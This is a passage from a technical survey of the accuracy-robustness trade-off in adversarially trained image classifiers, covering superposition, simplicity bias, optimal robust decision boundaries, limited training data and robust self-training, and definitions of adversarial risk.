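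*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) disputes how useful the fragile features are. It reports that they are of little use for training methods that don't need labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture, and calls them shortcuts specific to one way of training. But a shortcut still raises accuracy on the task it fits, so a classifier trained with labels may lose accuracy by giving it up.

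### Features that share neurons

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that the cause is superposition inside the network. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in the space of neuron activity. Activating one feature then slightly activates those that overlap with it. An ordinary picture activates few features at once, so the interference stays small and the network can learn to suppress it. An adversary can activate many at once, so that the interference adds up. If 40 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 raises "cat" by 0.4.

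Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks packed in more of them and generally became more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Adversarial training, which makes networks more robust, reduced the number of features per unit.

The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis instead estimated it from the error of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to break down internal activity into a few features at a time. The error was lower for ImageNet networks trained to be more robust, which suggests that their features overlap less. In the last stage of the network, images altered by PGD attacks also activated 2.8 times as many features as unmodified images. Gorton and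 Lewis acknowledge that other causes may contribute and that they cannot say how much superposition matters.

They suggest that a network can learn from the mislabelled pictures because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not test this. They also argue that if superposition is the main cause, the trade-off is "fundamental and unavoidable", since a robust network would have to represent fewer features. That argument applies only to a network of a given size. A larger one could represent the same features with less overlap, so the trade-off would be a limit of the hypothesis class and not of the images.

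*Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility in Neural Networks* also attributes adversarial fragility to the network. It finds that a network may withstand perturbations only 1/√d as large as the best classifier can, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 picture, 1/√d is about 1/55.

### Inserting constant pixels

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, raised standard accuracy without giving the network any new information about the pictures. They spread out the pixels of each CIFAR-10 picture and filled the gaps with a constant value, which made each side five times as long. They then trained an 18-layer residual network in the ordinary way and attacked it with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, letting the adversary change the inserted pixels too:

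| Input | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 90.47% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| With inserted pixels | 95.63% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| With inserted pixels, reset after the attack | 95.63% | 88.11% | 86.25% |

The original network's robustness was only 0.01%, so the fall to zero is not evidence of a trade-off, although Bai and colleagues describe the result as a gain in accuracy at the cost of robustness.

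The reset in the last row is not a defence either, because an adversary who knew about it would attack only the original pixels. The attack used here was aimed mostly at the inserted pixels, which the reset then restored to their constant value. Bai and colleagues say that their attack ignores the reset and that they use the reset as a diagnosis.

They conclude that the vulnerability comes almost entirely from the inserted pixels, but this does not hold in all of their own variations. When they only doubled the length of each side, standard accuracy was still 95.13%, yet accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00% even after the reset, so the changes to the original pixels were enough to fool the network.

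The source of the extra accuracy is also uncertain. Bai and colleagues argue that the constant pixels make the network easier to train by breaking symmetries among its parameters. The larger image size may also help, because the network's first layer halves the resolution of its input, which discards much more of a 32 × 32 picture than of an enlarged one.

Still, the experiment shows that fragility can come from pixels that predict nothing. The inserted pixels are the same in every picture, but the network became extremely sensitive to them. This sensitivity resembles Nakkiran's errors more than the useful features of Ilyas and colleagues. To test for a trade-off, one would have to insert the pixels into a robust network's training pictures and see whether its robustness fell as its accuracy rose.

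## Does the conflict disappear when the model is flexible enough?

The conflict disappears on some tasks, where a simple classifier may have to trade accuracy for robustness but a more complex one achieves both. If the classifier can take any form, resisting small enough perturbations reduces standard accuracy very little. These results don't establish whether the conflict disappears for photographs, because the flexibility needed can be enormous and the usual perturbation budgets may not be small enough.

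### A task that defeats only simple classifiers

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed a task in which the label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability and the input has n independent coordinates:

xᵢ = y with probability 0.51, and −y with probability 0.49

The adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, and the simple classifiers are the linear ones. Suppose there are n = 10,000 coordinates and the classifier predicts the sign of their sum. The sum has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of about 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. But the adversary can shift every coordinate by 0.5, which moves the sum by 5,000 and almost always reverses the prediction.

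A rule of this kind can protect itself only by adding up fewer coordinates:

| Coordinates used | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 5 | 51.9% | 20.0% |
| 101 | 58.0% | below 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 97.7% | practically zero |

For rules that give each coordinate a weight of 0 or 1, Nakkiran proved that

R(f) + S(f)^γ ≥ 1,

where R and S are again the robust and standard errors and γ is a positive constant that depends only on the budget. The proof compares two probabilities. A rule that uses k coordinates is certainly wrong when all k disagree with the label, so S is at least 0.49^k. Under attack, the rule is right only if the coordinates agree with the label much more often than they usually do, and the probability of this also shrinks exponentially with k. For a budget of 1/2, comparing the two rates gives γ ≈ 0.16. (Nakkiran gives the average agreement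 per coordinate as 0.01 instead of 0.02, which changes γ only slightly.) A standard error of 1% then implies a robust error of at least 52%. For linear rules with arbitrary weights, he proved only that the robust error stays above a fixed constant, about 11% at this budget, however large n is.

A slightly more complex classifier avoids the trade-off in Nakkiran's task. It rounds each coordinate to −1 or +1 before adding them up. A change of 1/2 is too small to affect the rounding, so accuracy is 97.7% with or without the attack. Any two different inputs in this task are 2 apart, so the adversary cannot make one look like another. The trade-off is unavoidable in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, because Gaussian noise hides the adversary's changes.

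Nakkiran concedes that rounding is something of a trick and gives a second construction that rules it out. The input consists of n random bits and one extra number, which reveals the label but is small enough for the adversary to erase. The label is a function g of the bits, chosen so that no program running in less than exponential time can predict it noticeably better than guessing. Reading the extra number gives perfect standard accuracy. A robust classifier has to compute g from the bits, for instance with a lookup table of 2ⁿ entries. For 100 bits, the table has about 10³⁰ entries, so a perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists, but nobody could run it. Nakkiran thinks such an extreme function is unlikely to occur in nature and suggests a more realistic case, in which the function is merely too hard for networks of a certain size.

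### How far the best robust boundary moves

Suppose that the classifier can divide the inputs between two classes in any way at all. Any remaining loss of accuracy then comes from the data and the budget. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, works out an example in which the inputs are numbers between −1 and 1. The densities of the two classes, each multiplied by the class's share of the inputs, are

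p₀(x) = (1 + x)/6 and p₁(x) = (1 − x)/3.

The densities cross at x = 1/3, so the Bayes classifier predicts class 1 to the left of that point and class 0 to the right.

Now let an adversary shift inputs by up to ε. Moving the boundary b slightly to the right makes the class 1 inputs at b − ε safe and exposes the class 0 inputs at b + ε. At the best boundary, the gain and the loss are equal:

p₁(b − ε) = p₀(b + ε), which gives b = (1 + ε)/3.

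The boundary moves because the slopes are unequal. Class 1 inputs become rarer twice as fast as class 0 inputs become more common, so at a distance ε from the crossing there are more class 1 inputs on one side than class 0 inputs on the other. García Trillos and Murray (2020) derived a general equation for this movement in *Adversarial Classification*. If p₀ rises at a rate a and p₁ falls at a rate c, the boundary initially moves by (c − a)/(c + a) for each unit of ε, which is always less than 1.

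The cost in standard accuracy is much smaller than the shift. Moving the boundary from the crossing to a distance s beyond it gives every input in between the label of the less common class. At a distance t from the crossing, the densities differ by (a + c)t, so the added standard error is

∫₀ˢ (a + c)t dt = (a + c)s²/2.

If s is proportional to ε, the cost is proportional to ε². The Bayes boundary minimises the standard error, and near a minimum a small step changes almost nothing. In Frank's example the cost is ε²/36:

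| Budget ε | Best robust boundary | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 22.22% | 22.22% |
| 0.1 | 0.367 | 22.25% | 26.89% |
| 0.2 | 0.400 | 22.33% | 32.00% |
| 0.25 | none (always class 1) | 33.33% | 33.33% |

At a budget of 0.1, the adversary raises the error by almost 5 points, but the best possible defense lowers standard accuracy by only 0.03 points. Frank also proved a more general bound, which applies when the boundary points move by at most ε and does not require the densities to cross linearly. In this example, that bound allows a loss of up to 27 points.

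The last row shows that the small loss of accuracy can grow abruptly. Once ε reaches √(3/2) − 1, or about 0.225, the best defence is to ignore the input and always predict the more common class, and the standard error jumps by 11 points.

The ε² rule also fails if the densities jump instead of crossing gradually. In another of Frank's examples, inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the probability of class 1 jumps from 1/4 to 3/4 at zero. For budgets ε up to 1/3, every boundary between −ε and ε is equally robust. A boundary at zero gives the best possible standard accuracy, but with a budget of 0.2, an equally robust boundary at 0.2 is 5 percentage points less accurate. Minimising only robust error doesn't favour the more accurate boundary.

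### The theorem for many dimensions

In higher dimensions the boundary is a surface, and its shape matters as well as its position. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, showed that the boundary error is ε times a kind of perimeter, which measures how many correctly labelled inputs lie within ε of the boundary. Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, proved that as ε shrinks, this quantity approaches the ordinary length or area of the boundary, weighted by the density of inputs along it if the densities are continuous. For small budgets, the best robust classifier therefore minimises roughly

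standard error + ε × weighted size of the boundary.

The second term pushes the boundary away from crowded regions and straightens its bends. The weighting makes this compatible with Nakkiran's claim that robustness needs complexity, even though a straighter boundary is simpler. In his task, the linear rule's flat boundary passes within about 0.02 of a typical input in ℓ∞ distance. The rounding classifier's boundary is far more jagged, but its weighted size is zero because it stays at least 1 away from every input.

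Morris and colleagues proved how far the boundary can move. They assume that inputs can occur everywhere and that the class densities are continuous, with a bounded rate of change near the Bayes boundary. The densities must also cross at a definite rate, meaning that the difference between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. Within any bounded region, the best robust classifier then differs from the Bayes classifier by a distance of at most

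- C₀√ε if the Bayes boundary is Lipschitz, which allows corners but not infinitely sharp spikes;
- C₁ε if the boundary is smooth, so that its direction changes only gradually.

The loss of standard accuracy is then at most of order ε for a boundary with corners and of order ε² for a smooth one, by the same calculation as in one dimension.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best robust classifier predicts class 1 at some point a distance D inside the territory of class 0. Morris and colleagues cut a ball of radius r around that point out of the class 1 region and compare the robust errors. The cut protects the class 0 inputs in the ball but exposes the class 1 inputs in a slightly larger ball, because the adversary can move inputs across the edge. Class 0 is more common in the ball by an amount proportional to D, while the extra rim adds error proportional to dε/r, where d is the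 number of dimensions. If D is too large, the cut lowers the robust error, which is impossible for the best robust classifier, so D is at most of order dε/r.

A ball of fixed radius fits next to a smooth boundary, so D is at most of order ε. Next to a corner, the ball's radius r has to shrink along with D. Setting r = D/2 makes D² at most of order ε, so D is at most of order √ε.

A right-angled corner shows why the square root is probably the best possible rate. Rounding off the tip over a length r shortens the boundary in proportion to r, which reduces the error from adversarial perturbations by about εr. But it also mislabels an area of order r² where the densities differ by about r, which adds error of order r³. The two effects balance when r is of order √ε.

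Morris and Murray (2024) proved an earlier, far weaker result in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*. They showed that the robust boundary approaches the Bayes boundary as the adversary's budget ε shrinks, but their bound on the distance between the two shrinks only as ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the input dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, halving ε reduces that bound by about 0.02%.

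### What the theorem can say about photographs

The new exponents do not depend on the dimension d, but the constants do. Morris and colleagues note that C₁ grows in proportion to d if the other properties of the densities stay fixed. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 8/255, d × ε is about 96, while two images can be at most 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance. The bound therefore restricts where the boundary can be only if the remaining factor in C₁ is below about 1/96.

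The formula nominally covers every ε up to 1, but the proof works only below a threshold that shrinks as the dimension grows. Above that threshold, Morris and colleagues make the constant so large that the bound exceeds the width of the region and holds automatically. The theorem is therefore compatible with sudden changes like the one in Frank's example, and with the striped distribution of Zhang and colleagues, which has no conflict at small budgets.

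Morris and colleagues also proved their bounds for a classifier learned from examples, the one that is most robust on a finite training set, provided the set is large enough. The proof needs examples in every tiny ball of the input space, so in d dimensions the set must contain roughly ε^(−1.5d) examples for a boundary with corners and slightly more than ε^(−2d) for a smooth one. With ten dimensions and ε = 0.1, that is 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰ examples. For CIFAR-10 pictures at the usual ε, the second number is over 10^9,000, compared with 50,000 actual training images. Morris and colleagues think the true requirement may be closer to ε^(−d), which for CIFAR-10 would still be far more images than anyone could collect.

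The theorem's assumptions may not hold for photographs either. The distances between benchmark images suggest that empty gaps separate real classes. If so, inputs do not occur everywhere and the class densities do not cross. A classifier can then be perfectly accurate and robust to small perturbations because its decision boundary can run through the gaps, and the theorem isn't needed to show that such a classifier exists.

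### Is a lack of capacity to blame?

A network's capacity is the range of functions it can represent. Deep networks have so much capacity that a lack of it seems unlikely to cause the accuracy losses seen in practice. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) cites a 2017 finding that deep networks easily fit completely random labels, even on ImageNet. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) found that deep networks can also fit adversarial versions of training images with random labels, although some adversarial training methods fail to converge on this task.

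But classifying new images robustly may take far more capacity than fitting the training set. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and Zhong, 2022) studied this for two well-separated classes and networks of ReLU units, a standard type of artificial neuron. Networks only mildly larger than necessary can reach high robust accuracy on the training data. On new data, a constant gap in robust accuracy remains unless network size grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

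If the data lie on a surface with only k dimensions, a model whose size is exponential in k is enough. Photographs probably vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so they could require a much smaller model, but nobody knows k precisely. Insufficient capacity therefore remains a possible explanation for errors on new images, though it cannot explain a failure to fit the training set. It would also be consistent with the smaller losses that Mądry and colleagues measured in wider networks.

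Extra capacity helps only if training uses it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this on artificial data in which some coordinates separate the classes in a simple pattern and others in a more complex one. With a small perturbation budget, adversarially trained networks relied only on the simple coordinates. With a larger budget, perfect robustness required both kinds, but adversarial training produced classifiers with 50% standard and robust accuracy, no better than guessing.

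*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that biasing image classifiers toward more complex functions generally improved their robustness to four gradient-based attacks. A bias toward simpler functions could still help against Pixle, an attack that uses only the network's output scores. Gradient masking might produce the same pattern, so these results are weak evidence that complexity itself makes a classifier robust.

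## Can too few training examples create the conflict on their own?

Too few training examples can create the conflict on their own. Raghunathan and colleagues constructed regression problems in which one function is perfectly accurate and robust, the learner can represent it, and every training label is correct. Robust training can still raise the error on unperturbed inputs, because a small training set leaves part of the function undetermined. With enough data, this increase disappears. Yang and colleagues found that robust networks trained on photographs lose accuracy mainly on new images, so a shortage of data probably explains part of that loss too, though nobody has shown that it explains all of it.

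### Correct labels that make predictions worse

In regression, the label is a number and the error is the average squared difference between prediction and label. Raghunathan and colleagues let the label be a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, y = x · θ*, without noise, and the learner has to find the weights θ*. If there are fewer training examples than weights, many sets of weights fit the examples exactly, and the learner chooses the set with the smallest Euclidean length. This rule is a simple model of training a large network, which also produces one of many functions that fit the data.

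Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with label 1. The shortest weight vector that fits this example is (0, 0, 1). The third weight is right, and the first two are zero because the example contains no information about them.

An adversary can now replace (0, 0, 1) with (1, 1, 0). The true label is still 1, but the standard fit predicts 0. The change isn't small, but in this setting it only has to preserve the label. Robust training adds the new point with its correct label, so the first two weights must add up to 1. The shortest weight vector that does this sets each of them to 0.5.

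Let the first two coordinates have mean zero, no correlation, and variances of 1 and 10. The error in each weight then counts in proportion to the variance of its coordinate:

| Fit | First weight | Second weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard fit | 0 | 0 | 1 × 1² + 10 × 0² = 1 |
| Fit with the added point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75 |

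The added point determines the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it between them. The learner divides it equally, which makes the first weight more accurate and the second less accurate. Because the second coordinate varies much more, the overall error increases.

### When added data are safe

Raghunathan and colleagues derived a general formula for the change in standard error. Let v be the part of the true weights that the added data reveal, w the part that remains unknown, and Σ the covariance matrix of the inputs. Then

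error of standard fit − error of fit with added data = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv.

The first term is the benefit of the new information and is never negative, but the second can be negative because learning v can make the predictions worse while w is missing. In the example, v = (0.5, 0.5) and w = (0.5, −0.5), so the terms are 2.75 and −4.5. Their sum is −1.75, which equals 1 − 2.75.

Any of these conditions guarantees that the added data do no harm:

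- The inputs vary equally in all directions.
- The original and added data together determine all the weights, so that w = 0.
- There is one added point, and it lies along an eigenvector of Σ, a direction whose variation is uncorrelated with that in the directions at right angles to it.

If both variances in the example had been 1, the added point would have lowered the error from 1 to 0.5. It raises the error only if the second variance is more than three times the first. The second condition explains why the conflict is temporary. Enough varied examples determine every weight, so the learner no longer has to guess any of them.

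In a more visual example, the true function is a staircase that rounds its input down to a whole number. Almost all inputs are whole numbers, and the rest are slightly above a whole number. At the whole numbers, the staircase coincides with a straight line. The learner fits the smoothest curve through its training points. If it trains on only a few whole numbers, it fits that line, which is nearly right on all these inputs.

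Robust training also requires the same output for slightly larger inputs. That requirement is correct, but it forces the curve to be flat at each training point. In one version of the problem, the curve then stays flat beyond the last training point. If the largest training input is 4, the straight line predicts 9 for an input of 9, while the robust curve predicts 4. For a family of such problems, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the ratio of the robust curve's error to the line's error grows at least as fast as the square of the number of steps.

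They also proved that a large loss can occur only if the true function is considerably more complex than the standard fit, meaning its weight vector is longer. The staircase meets this condition because a few examples are enough to learn a line that approximates it well, while learning the steps takes many.

### Robust self-training

The extra error comes from a bad guess about what the data leave open, so a better guess should remove it. Raghunathan and colleagues showed that robust self-training provides one. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, had used the method to raise robust accuracy. It has three steps:

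1. Train a standard model on the labelled examples.
2. Use that model to label a large set of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new model on both sets, with an ordinary loss on the original inputs and a robust loss on their perturbed versions.

The unlabelled inputs contain no new information about the true labels, but they show the directions in which real inputs vary most. In the regression setting, the method is limited to weights that fit the labelled data and give the same output before and after every allowed change. Among these, it selects the weights whose predictions on real inputs are closest to those of the standard fit.

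In the three-dimensional example, this means minimising θ₁² + 10θ₂² while keeping θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. The solution is (10/11, 1/11), which puts most of the sum on the coordinate that varies less. Its standard error is 1/11, or about 0.09, compared with 1 for the standard fit and 2.75 for the naive robust fit.

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training works for every noiseless linear problem of this kind if the changes preserve the label and unlabelled data are unlimited. Its standard error is never higher than that of the standard fit, and its robust error equals its standard error, which is the lowest the robust error can be.

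They then tested the method on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Some of the networks also trained on 500,000 unlabelled pictures, which Carmon and colleagues had taken from a collection called 80 Million Tiny Images:

| Training | Unlabelled pictures | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
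| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust consistency training | yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training raised standard accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by almost 13 points compared with plain adversarial training. This reduced the gap in standard accuracy between robust and ordinary training from 7.9 points to 3.4. However, ordinary training also benefits from unlabelled images, so ordinary self-training is a fairer comparison, and against it the gap is 4.6 points. Robust accuracy was measured with PGD attacks, and a stronger test would probably lower it.

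Robust consistency training uses the unlabelled pictures only to train the model to make stable predictions, without a standard model's labels. It had the lowest standard accuracy in the table, which suggests that extra pictures alone are not enough to restore accuracy and that the gain comes from the standard model's labels.

Extra pictures improve robustness almost as much without correct labels as with them. On SVHN, which comes with a large extra training set, Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from the extra pictures and still gained 4 to 10 points of robustness, within a point of the gain with labels.

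With a smaller network and smaller budgets, robust self-training eliminated the loss altogether:

| Training on all of CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy, budget 1/255 | Standard accuracy, budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.63% | 94.63% |
| Adversarial | 94.15% | 92.69% |
| Robust self-training | 95.58% | 95.15% |

The ordinary network in this table was trained without the unlabelled pictures, so part of the advantage comes from the extra data. Raghunathan and colleagues leave open whether enough unlabelled data would remove the loss at larger budgets.

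Some kinds of robustness don't reduce standard accuracy, even without extra training images. When the adversary could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its width, robust training raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training raised it further, to 95.8%.

### Does the loss grow or shrink with more data?

If a shortage of data causes the loss, the loss should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had reported what looks like the opposite: adversarial training helped standard accuracy when there were few training pictures and hurt it when there were many. The experiments differ in several ways:

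| | Tsipras and colleagues | Raghunathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | MNIST, CIFAR-10, Restricted ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
| CIFAR-10 training pictures | about 100 to 50,000 | 1,250 to 50,000 |
| CIFAR-10 budgets | ℓ∞ 2/255 to 8/255, ℓ2 20/255 to 320/255 | ℓ∞ up to 2/255 |
| Pictures used in robust training | all perturbed | equal weight on original and perturbed |

The two studies found similar results where their experiments overlap. Tsipras and colleagues also trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set with batches of half original and half perturbed pictures. With an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, standard accuracy fell from 92.20% to 90.13%, a loss of 2.1 points. Raghunathan and colleagues found a corresponding loss of 1.9 points.

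The disagreement is therefore about smaller training sets, and much of it comes from the choice of dataset. Tsipras and colleagues saw the benefit mainly on MNIST and describe it as "less pronounced" on the other two datasets. They suggest that insensitivity to small pixel changes may matter less for classifying photographs than for digits. On MNIST, small budgets did not reduce standard accuracy even with all the training data. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 gave 99.41%, compared with 99.31% for ordinary training and 97.79% for a budget of 2.5.

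Both findings could also be parts of one curve. With very few pictures, robust training may help by keeping the network from fitting chance patterns in the sample. As the training set grows, the ordinary network would improve faster and pull ahead, and with still more pictures the robust network would catch up. Raghunathan and colleagues' curve starts at 1,250 pictures, so it might show only this last stage.

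Neither experiment shows how large the gap would be with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues took the accuracy loss on full datasets as support for their theorem about unlimited data, while Raghunathan and colleagues took the shrinking gap as a sign that the trade-off could disappear. Both conclusions extrapolate from at most 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The gap in percentage points also tends to shrink with more data simply because all the networks make fewer errors. At 50,000 pictures and a budget of 2/255, Raghunathan and colleagues' adversarially trained network still made 36% more errors than the ordinary one.

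### Gaps that rise before they fall

*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proved that a gap of this shape can occur. In the simplest case, the input x is a single number with mean +1 for the class y = +1, mean −1 for the class y = −1, and a standard deviation of 2. The learner chooses a weight w between −1 and 1 to minimize the loss −y·w·x, so the best weight on unperturbed inputs is 1.

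A standard learner averages y·x over its training examples and sets w to 1 or −1 according to the sign of the average. A robust learner should use the input only if the average is larger in size than the adversary's budget, and otherwise set w to zero. The formula that Chen and colleagues give for the robust learner contains a slip: for a small average, it assigns the full weight with the wrong sign. Correcting it halves the gap between the two learners without changing the shape of the curve. The corrected gaps in average test loss are:

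| Training examples | Budget 0.9 | Budget 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

If the budget is below the class mean of 1, the gap rises and then falls towards zero as training examples are added. The robust learner eventually uses the input too, but it needs more examples before the average clearly exceeds the budget. The closer the budget is to 1, the more examples it needs. If the budget is above 1, the robust learner eventually ignores the input and the gap grows towards its maximum.

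The gap in this model is never negative, so the model does not reproduce the early benefit that Tsipras and colleagues saw. Chen and colleagues did find such a benefit in one-dimensional regression with normally distributed inputs. With a single training example, the standard fit divides the label by the input, so an input near zero makes the result very inaccurate. The standard fit has infinite expected squared error, while the robust fit's is finite.

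More data can also make the robust model itself less accurate, as well as widening the gap between it and the standard model. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) describes how the robust model's loss on unperturbed inputs changes as training data are added. The loss always falls if the adversary is weak, eventually rises if it is strong, and falls, rises and falls again in between. The paper's proof of the middle regime relies on the same faulty formula, and with the corrected weights the loss falls steadily whenever the budget is below the class mean. The result for strong adversaries still holds after the correction.

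Their simulations are better evidence for a middle regime because they do not use the formula. One simulation directly counted the errors of a learner that placed a threshold between two normal distributions with means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1. For perturbation budgets up to 0.5, the error on unperturbed inputs fell with more training data after the first three examples. For budgets between 0.7 and 1, it rose and then fell as examples were added. For budgets above 1, it kept rising.

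### Conflicts that more data reveal

Min and colleagues also proved that more data can hurt in a model where the learner minimises the number of errors. The inputs lie in N columns, each with one point of class +1 at height μ and one of class −1 at height −μ. The learner sets a boundary height for each column, using zero if the training data allow it.

Suppose the ℓ∞ budget is greater than 2μ and at most 1/2, and the learner sees the upper point of one column. To protect it, the learner has to lower the boundary by more than 2μ from that point, which puts the lower point on the wrong side. In a column without training examples, the boundary stays at zero and classifies both points correctly. The standard error after n examples is therefore

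½ × [1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ].

With ten columns, it is 5% after one example, 33% after ten and almost 50% after fifty.

The adversary can make the two points in each column identical, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 1/2. The learner starts with perfect standard accuracy only because its training examples do not yet show this conflict. More examples make the learner respond to a conflict that was already present. If the adversary's budget is below 2μ, the standard error is zero at every sample size. Min and colleagues say the model is too simple to represent real problems.

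To tell whether the conflict comes from too little data or from the distribution itself, one has to compare the trade-off a method achieves on a finite sample with the best possible trade-off. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) calculated both for noisy linear regression with Gaussian inputs and an ℓ2 adversary in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*.

With unlimited data, the best compromises between standard and robust error are all shrunken copies of the true weights. Smaller weights limit how far the adversary can move the prediction, but they fit unperturbed inputs less well. In one of the paper's settings, the noise and the true weights are equally strong and the adversary's budget is 0.5. By the paper's formulas, the most robust predictor in this setting shrinks the weights by almost half, which lowers the robust error from 2.05 to 1.76 and raises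 the standard error from 1 to 1.23.

This conflict is permanent, unlike the one Raghunathan and colleagues study, because Javanmard and colleagues let the adversary change inputs in every direction. Some of these changes alter the true function's output, but the adversary's success is still measured against the original label. Raghunathan and colleagues allow only changes that leave the true function's output the same, so the true function is perfectly robust.

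The result depends on the ratio of training examples to weights. Adversarial training gives a lower error on unaltered inputs than ordinary training when there are fewer examples than weights, but a higher one when there are many more examples than weights. As the ratio grows, the trade-off achieved by adversarial training approaches the best possible one. The model reproduces the reversal that Tsipras and colleagues observed, including a loss of accuracy that remains with unlimited data. We can't tell from the model whether the loss on photographs would also remain, because that depends on whether the permitted changes alter the correct answer.

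### Training pictures that help accuracy and harm robustness

The number of training pictures is not all that matters. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training pictures by how often a network misclassified them during training. They then removed the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest before adversarial training:

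| Training set | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 pictures | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Including the hardest pictures raised standard accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.6. More data of this kind improved accuracy at the expense of robustness instead of reducing the trade-off between them. The effect on robustness was weaker at smaller budgets, and removing much more than the hardest fifth of the pictures lowered robustness again.

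Lee and colleagues also trained networks on only 10,000 pictures, either the hardest or the easiest. Ordinary training reached 77.60% standard accuracy with the hardest pictures and 78.46% with the easiest. Adversarial training on the easiest pictures gave 61.63% standard and 39.56% robust accuracy, but training on the hardest gave only 19.92% and 8.68%. Guessing would give 10%. The hard pictures evidently contain plenty of information about the classes that ordinary training can use but adversarial training cannot.

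One explanation is that the hard pictures contain only fragile patterns, so a robust network can fit them only by memorizing them. Lee and colleagues assume this in a mathematical model and prove that more hard examples then lower robust accuracy, but the proof is not evidence that the assumption is true. In a more direct test, they left the 5,000 hardest pictures out of adversarial training, and the network classified none of them correctly under attack. When those pictures were included in training, its accuracy on them under attack could reach 100%. This fits memorization, but some of the difference is expected because they had selected the pictures that networks most often got wrong.

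Another explanation is that the dataset has too few pictures similar to the hard ones. In experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, robust networks missed rare kinds of pictures. If many of the hard pictures are of those kinds, more examples could make them learnable under attack. More examples would not help if the hard pictures contain only fragile patterns. Removing pictures from a fixed dataset cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

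Lee and colleagues prefer to keep the hard pictures but weaken their influence. They use label smoothing, which trains the network to be less than certain of the correct class, for instance about 90% sure. Applying it to the hard pictures raised robust accuracy about as much as removing them did, but reduced standard accuracy less. At least part of the standard accuracy lost by removing them could therefore be avoided using the same 50,000 pictures.

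## Does the answer depend on how adversarial error is defined?

In theory, the answer does depend on the definition. Under one reasonable definition, a classifier that labels every possible input correctly is also perfectly robust, so the data alone can never force a trade-off. The choice matters much less for the accuracy losses measured on photographs, because the definitions nearly agree when a classifier is accurate and small changes to an image don't change its true label. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that researchers have no universally agreed definition, and some of their apparent disagreements come from this.

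### Three ways to count an error

Suppose every input x has a single true label, c(x). Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions by what they compare with the classifier's answer at the perturbed input x′:

corrupted instance: Pr[ f(x′) ≠ c(x) for some x′ within ε of x ]

error region: Pr[ f(x′) ≠ c(x′) for some x′ within ε of x ]

prediction change: Pr[ f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′ within ε of x ]

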